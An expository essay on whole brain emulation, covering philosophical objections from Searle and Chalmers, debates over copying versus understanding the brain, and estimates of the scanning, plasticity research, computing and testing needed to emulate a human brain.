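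Searle rejects the idea that reproducing behaviour is enough for a mind. Some AI researchers responded to his Chinese room by imagining a program that simulates the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. They asked how the program could fail to understand the story if the speaker understands it. This "brain simulator reply" in effect describes whole brain emulation. According to *Objections and Responses*, lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, Searle found the reply strange coming from supporters of AI, because it seems to abandon their project of explaining the mind through programs without having to study the brain.

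Searle answered with a new version of his Chinese room. The man inside operates a system of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He follows instructions for opening and closing the valves, and the right answers in Chinese come out. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to suppose that the pipes do. He concluded that a program that copies only the formal pattern of neuron firings "won't have simulated what matters about the brain, namely its causal properties". He cares most about the brain's ability to produce intentional states, which are states about something, such as the belief that a hamburger is burnt.

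The obvious response is that the man and the pipes might understand Chinese together, even if neither does alone. Searle answered the same objection to the original room by supposing that the man memorises all the rules and does every step in his head. The man would then contain the whole system and, Searle argued, still understand no Chinese. It is hard to put much trust in that intuition when the system is a brain, because the man would have to keep track of a hundred trillion synapses, and nobody knows what that would be like.

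As with the original room, though, Searle's conclusion is about understanding and consciousness, not ability. The pipes produce the right answers even if he is correct, so someone who agrees with him can still predict that emulated accountants will do accounting work.

Chalmers thinks that Searle is also wrong about consciousness, and argues this by imagining a brain that gradually becomes an emulation. Surgeons replace one of the accountant's neurons with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the accountant's behaviour does not change. The surgeons repeat this until no biological neurons are left. The replacements could be processes on an outside computer that exchanges signals with the remaining tissue, in which case the accountant ends up as a whole brain emulation. At every stage the accountant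 claims to be conscious.

Three things could happen to the accountant's experience along the way. It could vanish suddenly, but then replacing one tiny component would take the accountant from full consciousness to none. It could fade, but then at some stage the accountant would see only washed-out colours while sincerely insisting that they were as vivid as ever, and no fault in the accountant's reasoning or attention would explain the mistake. Or it could stay as it was, which Chalmers finds much easier to believe than either of the others.

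The argument makes consciousness in an emulation plausible but does not prove it. It assumes perfect replacements, which would be impossible if Penrose were right about neurons. Chalmers also concedes in his later reply that fading experience is strange but not logically impossible, and a supporter of the biological theory can accept that experience would fade. If experience depends on the chemistry of neurons, removing the neurons removes the experience, and the devices produce more and more of the accountant's reassuring reports.

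Supporters of the biological theory have some evidence. Mandelbaum describes an experiment, published by George Sperling in 1960, in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. When asked to report as many letters as possible, they could name only three or four. But if a cue indicated one row after the letters had disappeared, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever row it was. The philosopher Ned Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve letters, although most were never available to report. That would count against the popular functional theory that a conscious state is one widely available to the rest of the mind. Other researchers interpret the results differently. An accurate emulation of a person would give the same answers as that person in the experiment, so the experiment cannot show whether the emulation is conscious.

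Mandelbaum tries to show that a lack of consciousness would affect an emulation's behaviour. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires. Without desires, it would have no reason to work, and even a billion such emulations would be giant calculators that nobody knew how to motivate. An emulation without desires might not even have beliefs, since many theories define beliefs partly by how they combine with desires to produce action.

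If he were right, an emulation that lacked consciousness would not be strong AI. But a working emulation could not have this problem. When the accountant wants to finish a tax return, neurons fire and move the accountant's hands. A model that reproduces the firing will also reproduce the typing. If the model sits idle, it has left out some physical cause of the accountant's behaviour, perhaps the neuromodulators that Mandelbaum says are missing from the connectome, and its builders can look for the fault as they would for any other. Feelings could make a further difference only if they moved neurons in a way that no physical model captures, in which case the brain would not be a machine.

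## Whether copying a brain solves the problem of strong AI

Suppose the emulated accountant keeps the books, learns nursing when asked, and generally behaves like a person. Its builders have made a machine with human intelligence, but they may be unable to explain how that intelligence works, just as someone who can't read Greek can copy a Greek poem letter by letter without knowing how to write another.

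A brain emulation could produce strong AI without explaining intelligence. If the strong AI problem is how to build an intelligent machine, a working emulation solves it. But emulation bypasses the scientific problem of how to produce intelligence by design, which is why Searle found it odd for AI researchers to fall back on brain simulation. People still disagree about whether anyone could build the machine without explaining intelligence, and about whether explaining intelligence might be easier.

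### Parts, rules and the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that an emulation needs only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. On this view, its builders need to know how a piece of cortex (the brain's outer layer) is organised and responds to signals, but not why it is organised that way. For example, neurons firing in rhythm may bind separate features, such as a ball's colour and shape, into one concept. If so, an accurate model of the neurons and their connections will produce the rhythm even if its programmers have never heard of the theory.

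Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* (2013) calls copying a brain without first understanding it "blind replication". Engineers normally have to understand a machine before they can build it, but a working brain already exists to copy.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to recognise which data matter and some knowledge of the brain's larger-scale activity to check that a model is working. An essay in The New Atlantis sets a stricter condition, that emulation will be possible only when someone can say which physical properties of the brain a model can leave out. That seems too strict, because builders who aren't sure whether a detail matters can include it if they have the capacity for the extra scanning and computing.

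### Eleven levels of detail

The cost of an emulation depends on how finely it models the brain. The neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a list of possible levels of detail at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. This list is separate from their ladder of success, which grades how well a copy behaves.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
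| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and ways of processing it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain regions and the connections between them that all members of a species share |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes, how readily neurons fire, and the changing states of synapses |
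| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents, ion concentrations and the channels that let ions through cell membranes |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism in each part of a cell |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those protein complexes are, and the cell's internal shape |
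| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

From level 4 onwards, each level adds detail to the one before it. A level 1 model would hardly be a copy, because its programmers would have to know what each part of the brain computes and write code to do the same. At level 10 they would need little theory beyond the mechanics of molecules, which physicists understand well, but they would need to know where every molecule was and have a vastly more powerful computer. The data required would also change, from a small amount of very complex information about mental processes to an enormous amount of simple information about the positions and types of molecules.

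A dispute over computing power illustrates the trade. In 2015 the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that running the brain's algorithms would take at least $10^{21}$ operations a second. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021) that this estimate includes a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch of the same neuron's dendrites, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. Someone who knows how signals gather along a dendrite can total the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches. With a few similar shortcuts, such as skipping synapses that haven't fired recently, Byrnes gets a figure about 50,000 times lower. He offers it only as a criticism of Dettmers, not as his own estimate.

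In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, the rough consensus was that whole brain emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, though later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was probably the minimum for capturing what is particular to one person's brain, and level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and random variation at synapses contribute. About a dozen people made these guesses, several of them already keen on emulation, and they had no working emulation to check them against.

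If the consensus is right, builders can do without a theory of intelligence, but they need a very good theory of neurons.

### The case for understanding first

Byrnes thinks the theory of neurons will be harder to get. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that evolution can achieve a simple, useful result by a hopelessly complicated mechanism. For example, a programmer can produce a steady rhythm with one line of Python, while lobsters and their relatives produce one with a cluster of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion. According to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes but hadn't checked, researchers have the cluster's wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but still can't fully explain how the rhythm arises.

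Sandberg and Bostrom mention the same ganglion as one of the few circuits with models that are not much simpler than the circuit itself. So the example also gives their side some support, because it suggests that researchers can model a circuit in detail before they can explain how it works.

Byrnes also describes a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 by artificial evolution on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts by exploiting physical quirks that an engineer would have ignored, and as a result it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. This is some evidence against Hanson's argument that evolution insulates a brain's signals from its other physical properties, although natural selection would weed out a circuit that failed whenever its hardware varied slightly.

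Byrnes therefore favours what he calls brain-inspired AGI, a form of brain-derived AI, which uses mechanisms learned from the brain without copying any particular brain. Researchers would work out what a circuit does and write ordinary code that does the same. He expects the principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system, because researchers know which human abilities they want to explain, such as holding conversations and inventing technology. An oddity in a worm's neurons might be an accident, or might help the worm in a situation that comes up once every five generations.

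Byrnes is most confident about the cortex, which he thinks learns in a fairly uniform way, and much less confident about the older regions behind our instincts. The lobster's rhythm is also an unusually easy case. Programmers already know how to produce a rhythm, but knowing that a program should be able to hold a conversation isn't enough to write it. Byrnes thinks researchers already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence, but he admits that this is a gut feeling.

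His argument against emulation itself is stronger. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he describes neurons in the hypothalamus that fire together every few minutes during suckling, releasing pulses of the hormone oxytocin that make milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions connected these neurons, and researchers needed decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses from the behaviour of individual cells. In that model, published in 2008, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as inputs. A program could produce the pulses without modelling the cells, by generating one every few minutes.

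Those researchers at least knew what they were trying to reproduce. If an emulation misbehaved, its builders might not know where to look for the cause or which missing detail to add, because they would not know what each circuit does. They could compare each simulated piece of tissue with recordings from living tissue without knowing what the tissue is for, but they could still miss causes that act slowly. For example, an animal that feels ill a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid that food, apparently because the taste sets off chemical changes in certain neurons, one lasting about three hours and another about eight. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the past few seconds would not be able to make sense of their data.

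Sandberg and Bostrom ask for "some functional understanding", which could therefore turn out to be a great deal. It still might not amount to a theory of intelligence, since someone could know how a brain times the release of milk without knowing how it does accounts.

Copying also takes far more computing power than reproducing a known function. In an update to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes cites an emulator that runs very old video games by simulating every transistor, so nobody has to work out the games' rules. One of them is *Pong*, a 1972 game with a ball, two paddles and a score. In 2011, even the fastest computer available couldn't run *Pong* on the emulator at full speed, though a beginner can write a version that runs on almost any computer.

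A less extreme example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. In the 1990s, imperfect emulators ran its games well on 25-megahertz PCs, while a later attempt at a perfect emulator struggled on a PC with over a hundred times that clock speed. Byrnes guesses, by his own account without justification, that running the brain's learning algorithms directly would take about a hundred times less computing than simulating the neurons that carry them out. Computers have improved by a factor of a hundred several times before, so a difference of that size would delay emulation without ruling it out.

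In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, the writer Tim Tyler is happy for engineers to take hints from the brain but calls the idea of copying one "a ridiculous joke". He points out that engineers didn't learn to fly by scanning birds or build the Hoover Dam by scanning a beaver dam. He expects other kinds of machine intelligence to arrive well before emulation becomes feasible, leaving little demand for it. He also doubts that anyone would buy a toilet-cleaning robot with human ambitions, such as emigrating to Australia and becoming a TV star.

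Tyler's best argument is that emulating a brain differs from emulating software. Programmers write an emulator when the program they want to move is much more complicated than the machine it runs on. In a brain, he argues, most of the complexity comes from the fine structure of the tissue and from the environment, so the emulator would be the hard part. He also sees no clear division between the brain's hardware and software.

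This underrates what a scan would provide. An adult's knowledge and skills depend on the strengths of the brain's synapses, and a good enough scan would supply those without anyone having to program them. But developers have got a long way by training AI instead of copying brains, which supports Tyler's flight analogy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work.

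### Hanson's bet on brain cells

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson argues that optimists about ordinary AI make the wrong comparison. Both approaches, he says, require people to understand something well enough to build a working substitute for it. Ordinary AI requires this understanding of an entire brain, while emulation requires it only of how brain cells take in signals, change state and send signals on. The model can ignore how cells reproduce or defend themselves. If cells process signals in a simple way, the scan also needs less detail and the emulation needs less computing.

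A brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains. Our best substitute for a brain could still be simpler than our best substitute for a cell, but Hanson thinks this would require an odd combination of facts, and he bets against it. People would have to soon find a design for intelligence far simpler than evolution's, and evolution's design would have to depend on complicated cells that even clever modelling couldn't simplify. The cells that handle the first stages of sight and hearing seem to do fairly simple things for the brain, and most cells in other organs do simple things for the body. Hanson adds that humans perform a very wide range of tasks, and artificial systems have managed only a small part of that range.

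That last point is much weaker now that a single trained model can write software, translate and discuss medicine. In his comparison, he also overlooks that developers don't have to write a substitute for everything a brain does, because they can write a learning procedure and let the system learn the rest from data. It would be fairer to compare brain cells with the machinery by which brains learn.

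Byrnes makes a rough version of that comparison. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain, so he infers that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional components to understand. A bottom-up model instead has to describe every distinct type of neuron and synapse, and he suspects there may be about as many of those. Nobody has a reliable count of either, but if the numbers are similar, the advantage Hanson claims largely disappears.

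### A perfectly copied chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether having a complete copy of a system quickly leads to an explanation of how it works. It used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from that tracing, in effect an emulation made from a connectome, could run classic games.

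Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as three behaviours and studied the chip with standard methods from neuroscience. They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and some transistors were necessary for only one game. The transistors only carry out simple operations such as addition, which the games happen to use differently, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

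Other methods misled Jonas and Kording in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed brain-like rhythms that were only a by-product of the computation. An analysis of activity across the whole chip did identify its clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. Even so, the results fell far short of what an electrical engineering student learns about how transistors form logic gates, how gates form adders and memory registers, and how these work together to follow a program's instructions.

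Communications of the ACM reported Jonas and Kording's conclusion as "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics." That confuses duplicating a system with explaining it. Jonas and Kording had an excellent duplicate of the chip but failed to explain it.

Jonas and Kording didn't show that the chip is impossible to explain, since engineers designed it and understand it completely. They recorded it only while the games were starting up, and they suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. In most other ways the chip was an easy subject. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and plenty of noise. The chip also divides neatly into modules, and Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points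 out that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy.

### Experiments on a copied mind

If builders copied the accountant without understanding the brain, they wouldn't know which features of the copy made it intelligent or what would happen if they changed one. Byrnes imagines such an emulation as a "binary blob", a file that runs one person perfectly but usually breaks if anyone alters it. A reverse-engineered emulation would have labelled parts, so its owners could try giving it a larger cortex or different drives. The Lifeboat Foundation's essay suggests that even a copy made without this understanding could be improved by trial and error, with an emulated person changing copies of itself and checking the results.

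Researchers could learn about intelligence in the same way. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes emulations as attractive because they combine the realism of a living brain with the convenience of a computer model. A researcher could save the accountant's state, silence a group of neurons, set a tax problem, then restore the saved state and silence a different group. Jonas and Kording could experiment on their chip just as freely, and their results still didn't explain how it worked. But the accountant could follow instructions and do one kind of task at a time, which would make the results easier to interpret. If the copy were conscious, though, many of these experiments would be as hard to justify as the same experiments on the accountant.

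Building emulations would also test some of the assumptions behind them. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that if some of the brain's activity is uncomputable in a way that affects behaviour, accurate models will show major discrepancies. They think apparent success would be persuasive evidence that the same mental states can arise in different physical materials, though it probably wouldn't convince Searle.

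The most valuable experiment for AI might be to remove detail. Researchers could start with a level 6 emulation, replace some of its chemistry with a simpler rule, and see whether the accountant could still learn nursing. From each replacement that worked, researchers would learn something that intelligence doesn't need, and many such replacements might lead to a model simple enough to understand. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can leave out.

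## What a human brain emulation needs and when it is expected

Experiments like these require a human emulation, which nobody has built yet. To build one, researchers would have to scan a brain's wiring, find the rules by which neurons respond and change, and run the resulting model on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues supply most of the basic figures. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, uses them to estimate what this work would cost. Djbinder worked out many of the estimates with the AI model Claude and calls them rough, so they are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as exact figures.

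### Scanning the wiring

To trace a brain's wiring, a microscope has to resolve details about 15 nanometres across. One microscope-year is a year of continuous imaging by one microscope.

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 to 300,000 | Current imaging speeds |
| Expansion microscopy as first demonstrated | 900,000 | A thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex |
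| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | A combination that nobody has built yet |

The lower figure for electron microscopy comes from the memo, in which Djbinder multiplied 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain by 2,400, because a human brain is about 2,400 times larger. The memo describes the mouse scan as if it had already happened, but nobody has a mouse connectome. According to Asimov Press, a 2023 Wellcome Trust report gave a similar estimate, that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years. The higher figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for ten years.

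In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells to 16 to 24 times its original width, which makes the synapses visible under an ordinary light microscope. The first system that could trace every neuron this way was slower than an electron microscope. A different light microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but its images are not yet sharp enough for this purpose. If engineers can combine the two systems, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. Djbinder estimates that this would cost roughly $4 billion, compared with $100 billion for electron microscopy.

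Expansion microscopy also reveals some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses. Researchers can label four to six proteins in each round of imaging, and up to about 20 by staining the same tissue repeatedly. Each extra round adds time and cost. Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, warns in his essay for Asimov Press that a faithful model might need hundreds of labels. At five labels a round, 200 labels would take 40 rounds, and the 16,000 microscope-years would become 640,000.

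Proofreading the software's tracing of each neuron is slow. In a sample of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, imaged in enough detail to see synapses, experts needed over 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Schons credits with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold. That would still leave nearly four billion hours, but many researchers expect software to take over almost all of it soon.

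The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The finished description of the wiring would be about a million times smaller. At 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, it would take up about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. In principle, the builders could delete the images after tracing the wiring, but it would be unwise to do so before they knew they had extracted everything the model needs.

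Cost estimates for a mouse connectome have fallen quickly. The Wellcome Trust report put imaging at $200–300 million, proofreading at $7–21 billion, and the project's duration at up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. Scaling up from the mouse at current equipment prices would put the cost of a first human connectome at about $100 billion. The memo's $4 billion estimate is much lower, partly because it assumes the faster optics and seems to cover only the microscopes.

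The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

Scanning destroys the brain, so if builders discover afterwards that they failed to label an important protein, they can't label it and scan that brain again. Djbinder therefore expects them to scan and emulate at least one mouse, and probably several, before they risk a human brain.

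### Finding the rules

A scan shows where the synapses are, but the builders also need to know how neurons respond to the signals they receive. They could learn a lot by recording neurons in a living brain. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once, or between 1% and 2% of the brain's neurons, but only near the surface, because tissue scatters light. In human patients undergoing surgery, researchers have used a fine electrode to record about 100 neurons at a time, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a complete human brain will never be possible. The builders will therefore have to predict how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules.

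The memo sorts the rules by how fast they act. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Over the next few seconds, recent use can temporarily strengthen or weaken its synapses (short-term plasticity). Lasting changes in synaptic strength take minutes to hours, and synapses form and disappear over days to weeks.

Neuroscientists understand the fast rules fairly well. They have tested the equations for electrical signals in neurons for decades, and even simplified models reproduce the spikes of real neurons where recordings exist. It isn't clear whether a model can treat each neuron as a single point or has to divide it into compartments, which could take about 100 times as much computing. Djbinder also points out that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, which suggests that the fast rules tolerate some error. This evidence is weaker than it seems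 because the patient's remaining neurons all follow the right rules, whereas a wrong rule in an emulation would affect every neuron.

The slow rules that govern how synapses change are the main unknown. Researchers have equations for how a synapse strengthens or weakens when they stimulate it in particular ways in the laboratory, but they don't know whether the equations also hold for the brain's irregular everyday activity. To find out, they would have to follow the same synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, in enough detail to see what had changed. Electron and expansion microscopy provide the detail but need dead tissue, so they can capture each brain only once. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but conditions in the dish may not resemble those in a brain.

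Small chemical differences seem to affect learning a great deal. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and so does lack of sleep. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. An equation that takes only spikes as its input can't represent these effects. Djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to resemble someone who has taken a drug for a long time, recognisable but with changed learning, emotions and personality.

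### Why a frozen emulation fails

Most existing models leave out the slow rules, which avoids the problem but produces a frozen emulation. According to the memo, a frozen human emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer.

Suppose someone asks the frozen accountant to find an error in a company's accounts. The accountant can read the first page and briefly remember a few figures through ongoing neural activity and short-term plasticity. But remembering anything half an hour later requires lasting changes to synapses, which the emulation can't make. The accountant would forget the first page and eventually the question.

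Some people with brain damage have a similar problem. Henry Molaison could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he could hold a sensible conversation, and he lived for another 55 years. His case suggests that a frozen emulation might manage small talk for more than a few minutes. But unlike a frozen emulation, Molaison could still learn new movements with practice, and his neurons could still adjust their synapses to keep their activity in a healthy range. The estimate of "seconds or minutes" is a judgement, because nobody has a human emulation to freeze.

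### The price of the slow rules

Researchers would need a large set of examples to work out the slow rules, each recording a neuron's type, its state, the inputs it received and how it had changed some time later. Ordinary brain scans such as fMRI can't supply them, because they average over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules would produce the same average.

The most direct method is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then kill them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. The memo estimates a cost of $30 to $100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of a scan, but a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many the builders would need. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule whatever its neighbours are doing. If the rules depend heavily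 on context, even a hundred million might be too few, and results from a dish might not apply to a brain at all. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, which more money can't shorten.

Researchers could instead simulate the molecules. One recent simulation of ten seconds in a single dendritic spine (a tiny bump on a dendrite that receives a synapse) took about 2,400 hours of processor time. Plasticity takes minutes or hours and involves many more kinds of molecule, so djbinder estimates that each simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million. But a simulation records every molecule at every moment, whereas an experiment in a dish gives one snapshot. Better algorithms could make simulations much cheaper.

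Whatever method researchers use, they might have to do most of this work only once. Djbinder thinks most differences between people lie in their wiring, so rules that work for one brain should largely work for others.

### Forty years with a worm's connectome

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that a wiring diagram alone is not enough for emulation. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 and have since mapped about ten more worms, but no emulation can yet do everything a worm does. Computing power is not the obstacle. The worm has only 300 neurons, and according to Asimov Press, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

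One reason, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is that the connectome doesn't give the neurons' electrical properties, which researchers have measured directly in only a few neurons. Another is that the worm bends and twists so much that its neurons are hard to track. The best recordings cover about half of them, for minutes at a time.

Some of the worm's signals don't follow the wiring either. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with.

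The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons control a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements through its simulated surroundings change what the neurons sense next. The model worm follows a chemical signal in a zigzag similar to a real worm's. When Zhao and colleagues removed either the synapses or the neurons' branches, activity across the network broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

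Zhao and colleagues checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. They had no such measurements for the synapses, so they used a program that adjusted the synapses' strengths until the network's pattern of activity resembled recordings from living worms. Many different sets of strengths can produce similar activity, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the program found a real worm's synapse strengths.

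BAAIWorm also doesn't change with experience, so unlike a living worm it can't learn to approach a smell it associates with food. It doesn't represent any particular worm either.

Some of the difficulty of emulating the worm may not apply to other animals. Few of its neurons are thought to fire spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses. Models of the fruit fly have already got further with a connectome and very simple model neurons. But a worm is much easier to study than a person, and researchers still haven't emulated one after forty years of access to its wiring.

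### Running the model

The third task is mostly a matter of computing power. In the more detailed of two models that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed, each neuron has five compartments and the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. The memo gives the cost as 3.45 million operations a second for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is

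$$(8.6 \times 10^{10})(3.45 \times 10^{6}) + (1.7 \times 10^{14})(8 \times 10^{4}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations a second. The synapses account for 98% of it.

Djbinder calculates that the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that many AI developers use. Moving the data would take more chips, because a computer that reads the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second has to move 27 billion gigabytes a second. Djbinder thinks this would take 400,000 to a million chips, even with efficient reuse of data.

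Almost all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second on average, so in at least 99.9% of the updates no spike reaches a given synapse. Between spikes, the synapse returns to its resting state along a predictable curve. For example, a current $I$ that fades with time constant $\tau$ follows

$$I(t + \Delta t) = I(t)\, e^{-\Delta t / \tau}$$

A program therefore doesn't need to update the synapse until the next spike arrives, when it can calculate the current state in one step. This takes about 100 operations per spike. At one spike a second, that is 800 times less work than 80,000 operations a second.

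The saving for the whole model is much smaller because the program still has to update every neuron 10,000 times a second, which takes 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and graphics chips are slow at fetching synapses from scattered places in memory. Djbinder expects an overall saving of 10 to 50 times. Storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the speed again, but including slow plasticity, which the original model left out, roughly doubles the work. The final estimate is 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, about 14 to 47 times lower than the first estimate.

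At that point memory is the limit, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, even if no spike has reached it recently. Djbinder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The lower figures assume that the builders can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe in a detailed brain model.

The number of synapses is uncertain too. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The most precise estimate they cite is 164 trillion for the neocortex alone, nearly as many as the 170 trillion djbinder uses for the whole brain. If the true number is several times djbinder's, the emulation will need several times as many chips.

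Computing looks like the easiest of the three tasks, because AI companies already run clusters with tens of thousands of graphics chips. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 of these chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, largely because the chips had to wait for messages from one another. The researchers estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show a single neuron.

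### Testing the copy

The builders could compare an emulation's neural activity with recordings they had not used to fit the model. They could also give it a body and compare its behaviour with the original's. Zanichelli and colleagues also want interference tests, in which researchers silence or stimulate the same neurons in the animal and the model and check whether both respond alike. A model that had only learned to imitate normal activity would probably fail these tests.

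Small animals are the best place to start. Researchers recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In 2025 they published ZAPBench, a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict the fish's neural activity. They expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. With both kinds of data from one animal, a modeller can check whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

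Recordings from a person would cover only a tiny part of the brain, so tests of a human emulation would have to rely mostly on behaviour. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a set of tests covering a wide range of skills. The accountant would take them before the scan and the emulation afterwards, and how closely their results matched would measure the emulation's fidelity. Linssen and Koene admit that a single overall score is hard to define, and they expect people to differ over how much fidelity they are willing to pay for.

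People also perform differently from one day to the next, so it would be sensible to test the accountant twice before the scan. If the emulation's results differ from the accountant's by no more than the accountant's two results differ from each other, the match is as close as can reasonably be expected. Even a close match in behaviour can't confirm that the emulation works the same way inside.

For strong AI, the important question is whether the emulation can learn, and testing this would be slow and expensive. The memo puts the emulation's top speed at about five times that of a human brain, so a one-year nursing course would take it at least ten weeks. At djbinder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, running it nonstop for that long would cost about $70 million. If a mistake in the slow rules showed up only near the end of the course, the builders would have to correct it and start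 again.

### Forecasts

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives the often-cited date of 2064 as Sandberg's median prediction for when whole brain emulation will first be available. The date comes from a Monte Carlo model that Sandberg made after the 2008 roadmap, though writers sometimes credit it to the roadmap itself.

In a Monte Carlo model, the forecaster chooses a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity, such as the future price of computing or the level of detail that an emulation needs. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates when emulation would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the date by which emulation has arrived in half of the runs. This is a good way to combine many uncertainties, but the result depends on the ranges, which are one person's judgement. The model also can't account for obstacles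 the forecaster didn't think of.

In the essay for Asimov Press, Schons draws on conversations with dozens of experts and trends in the technology to predict that researchers could accurately emulate a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. That would probably take about $100 million. If they succeed, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could also take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the end of the century.

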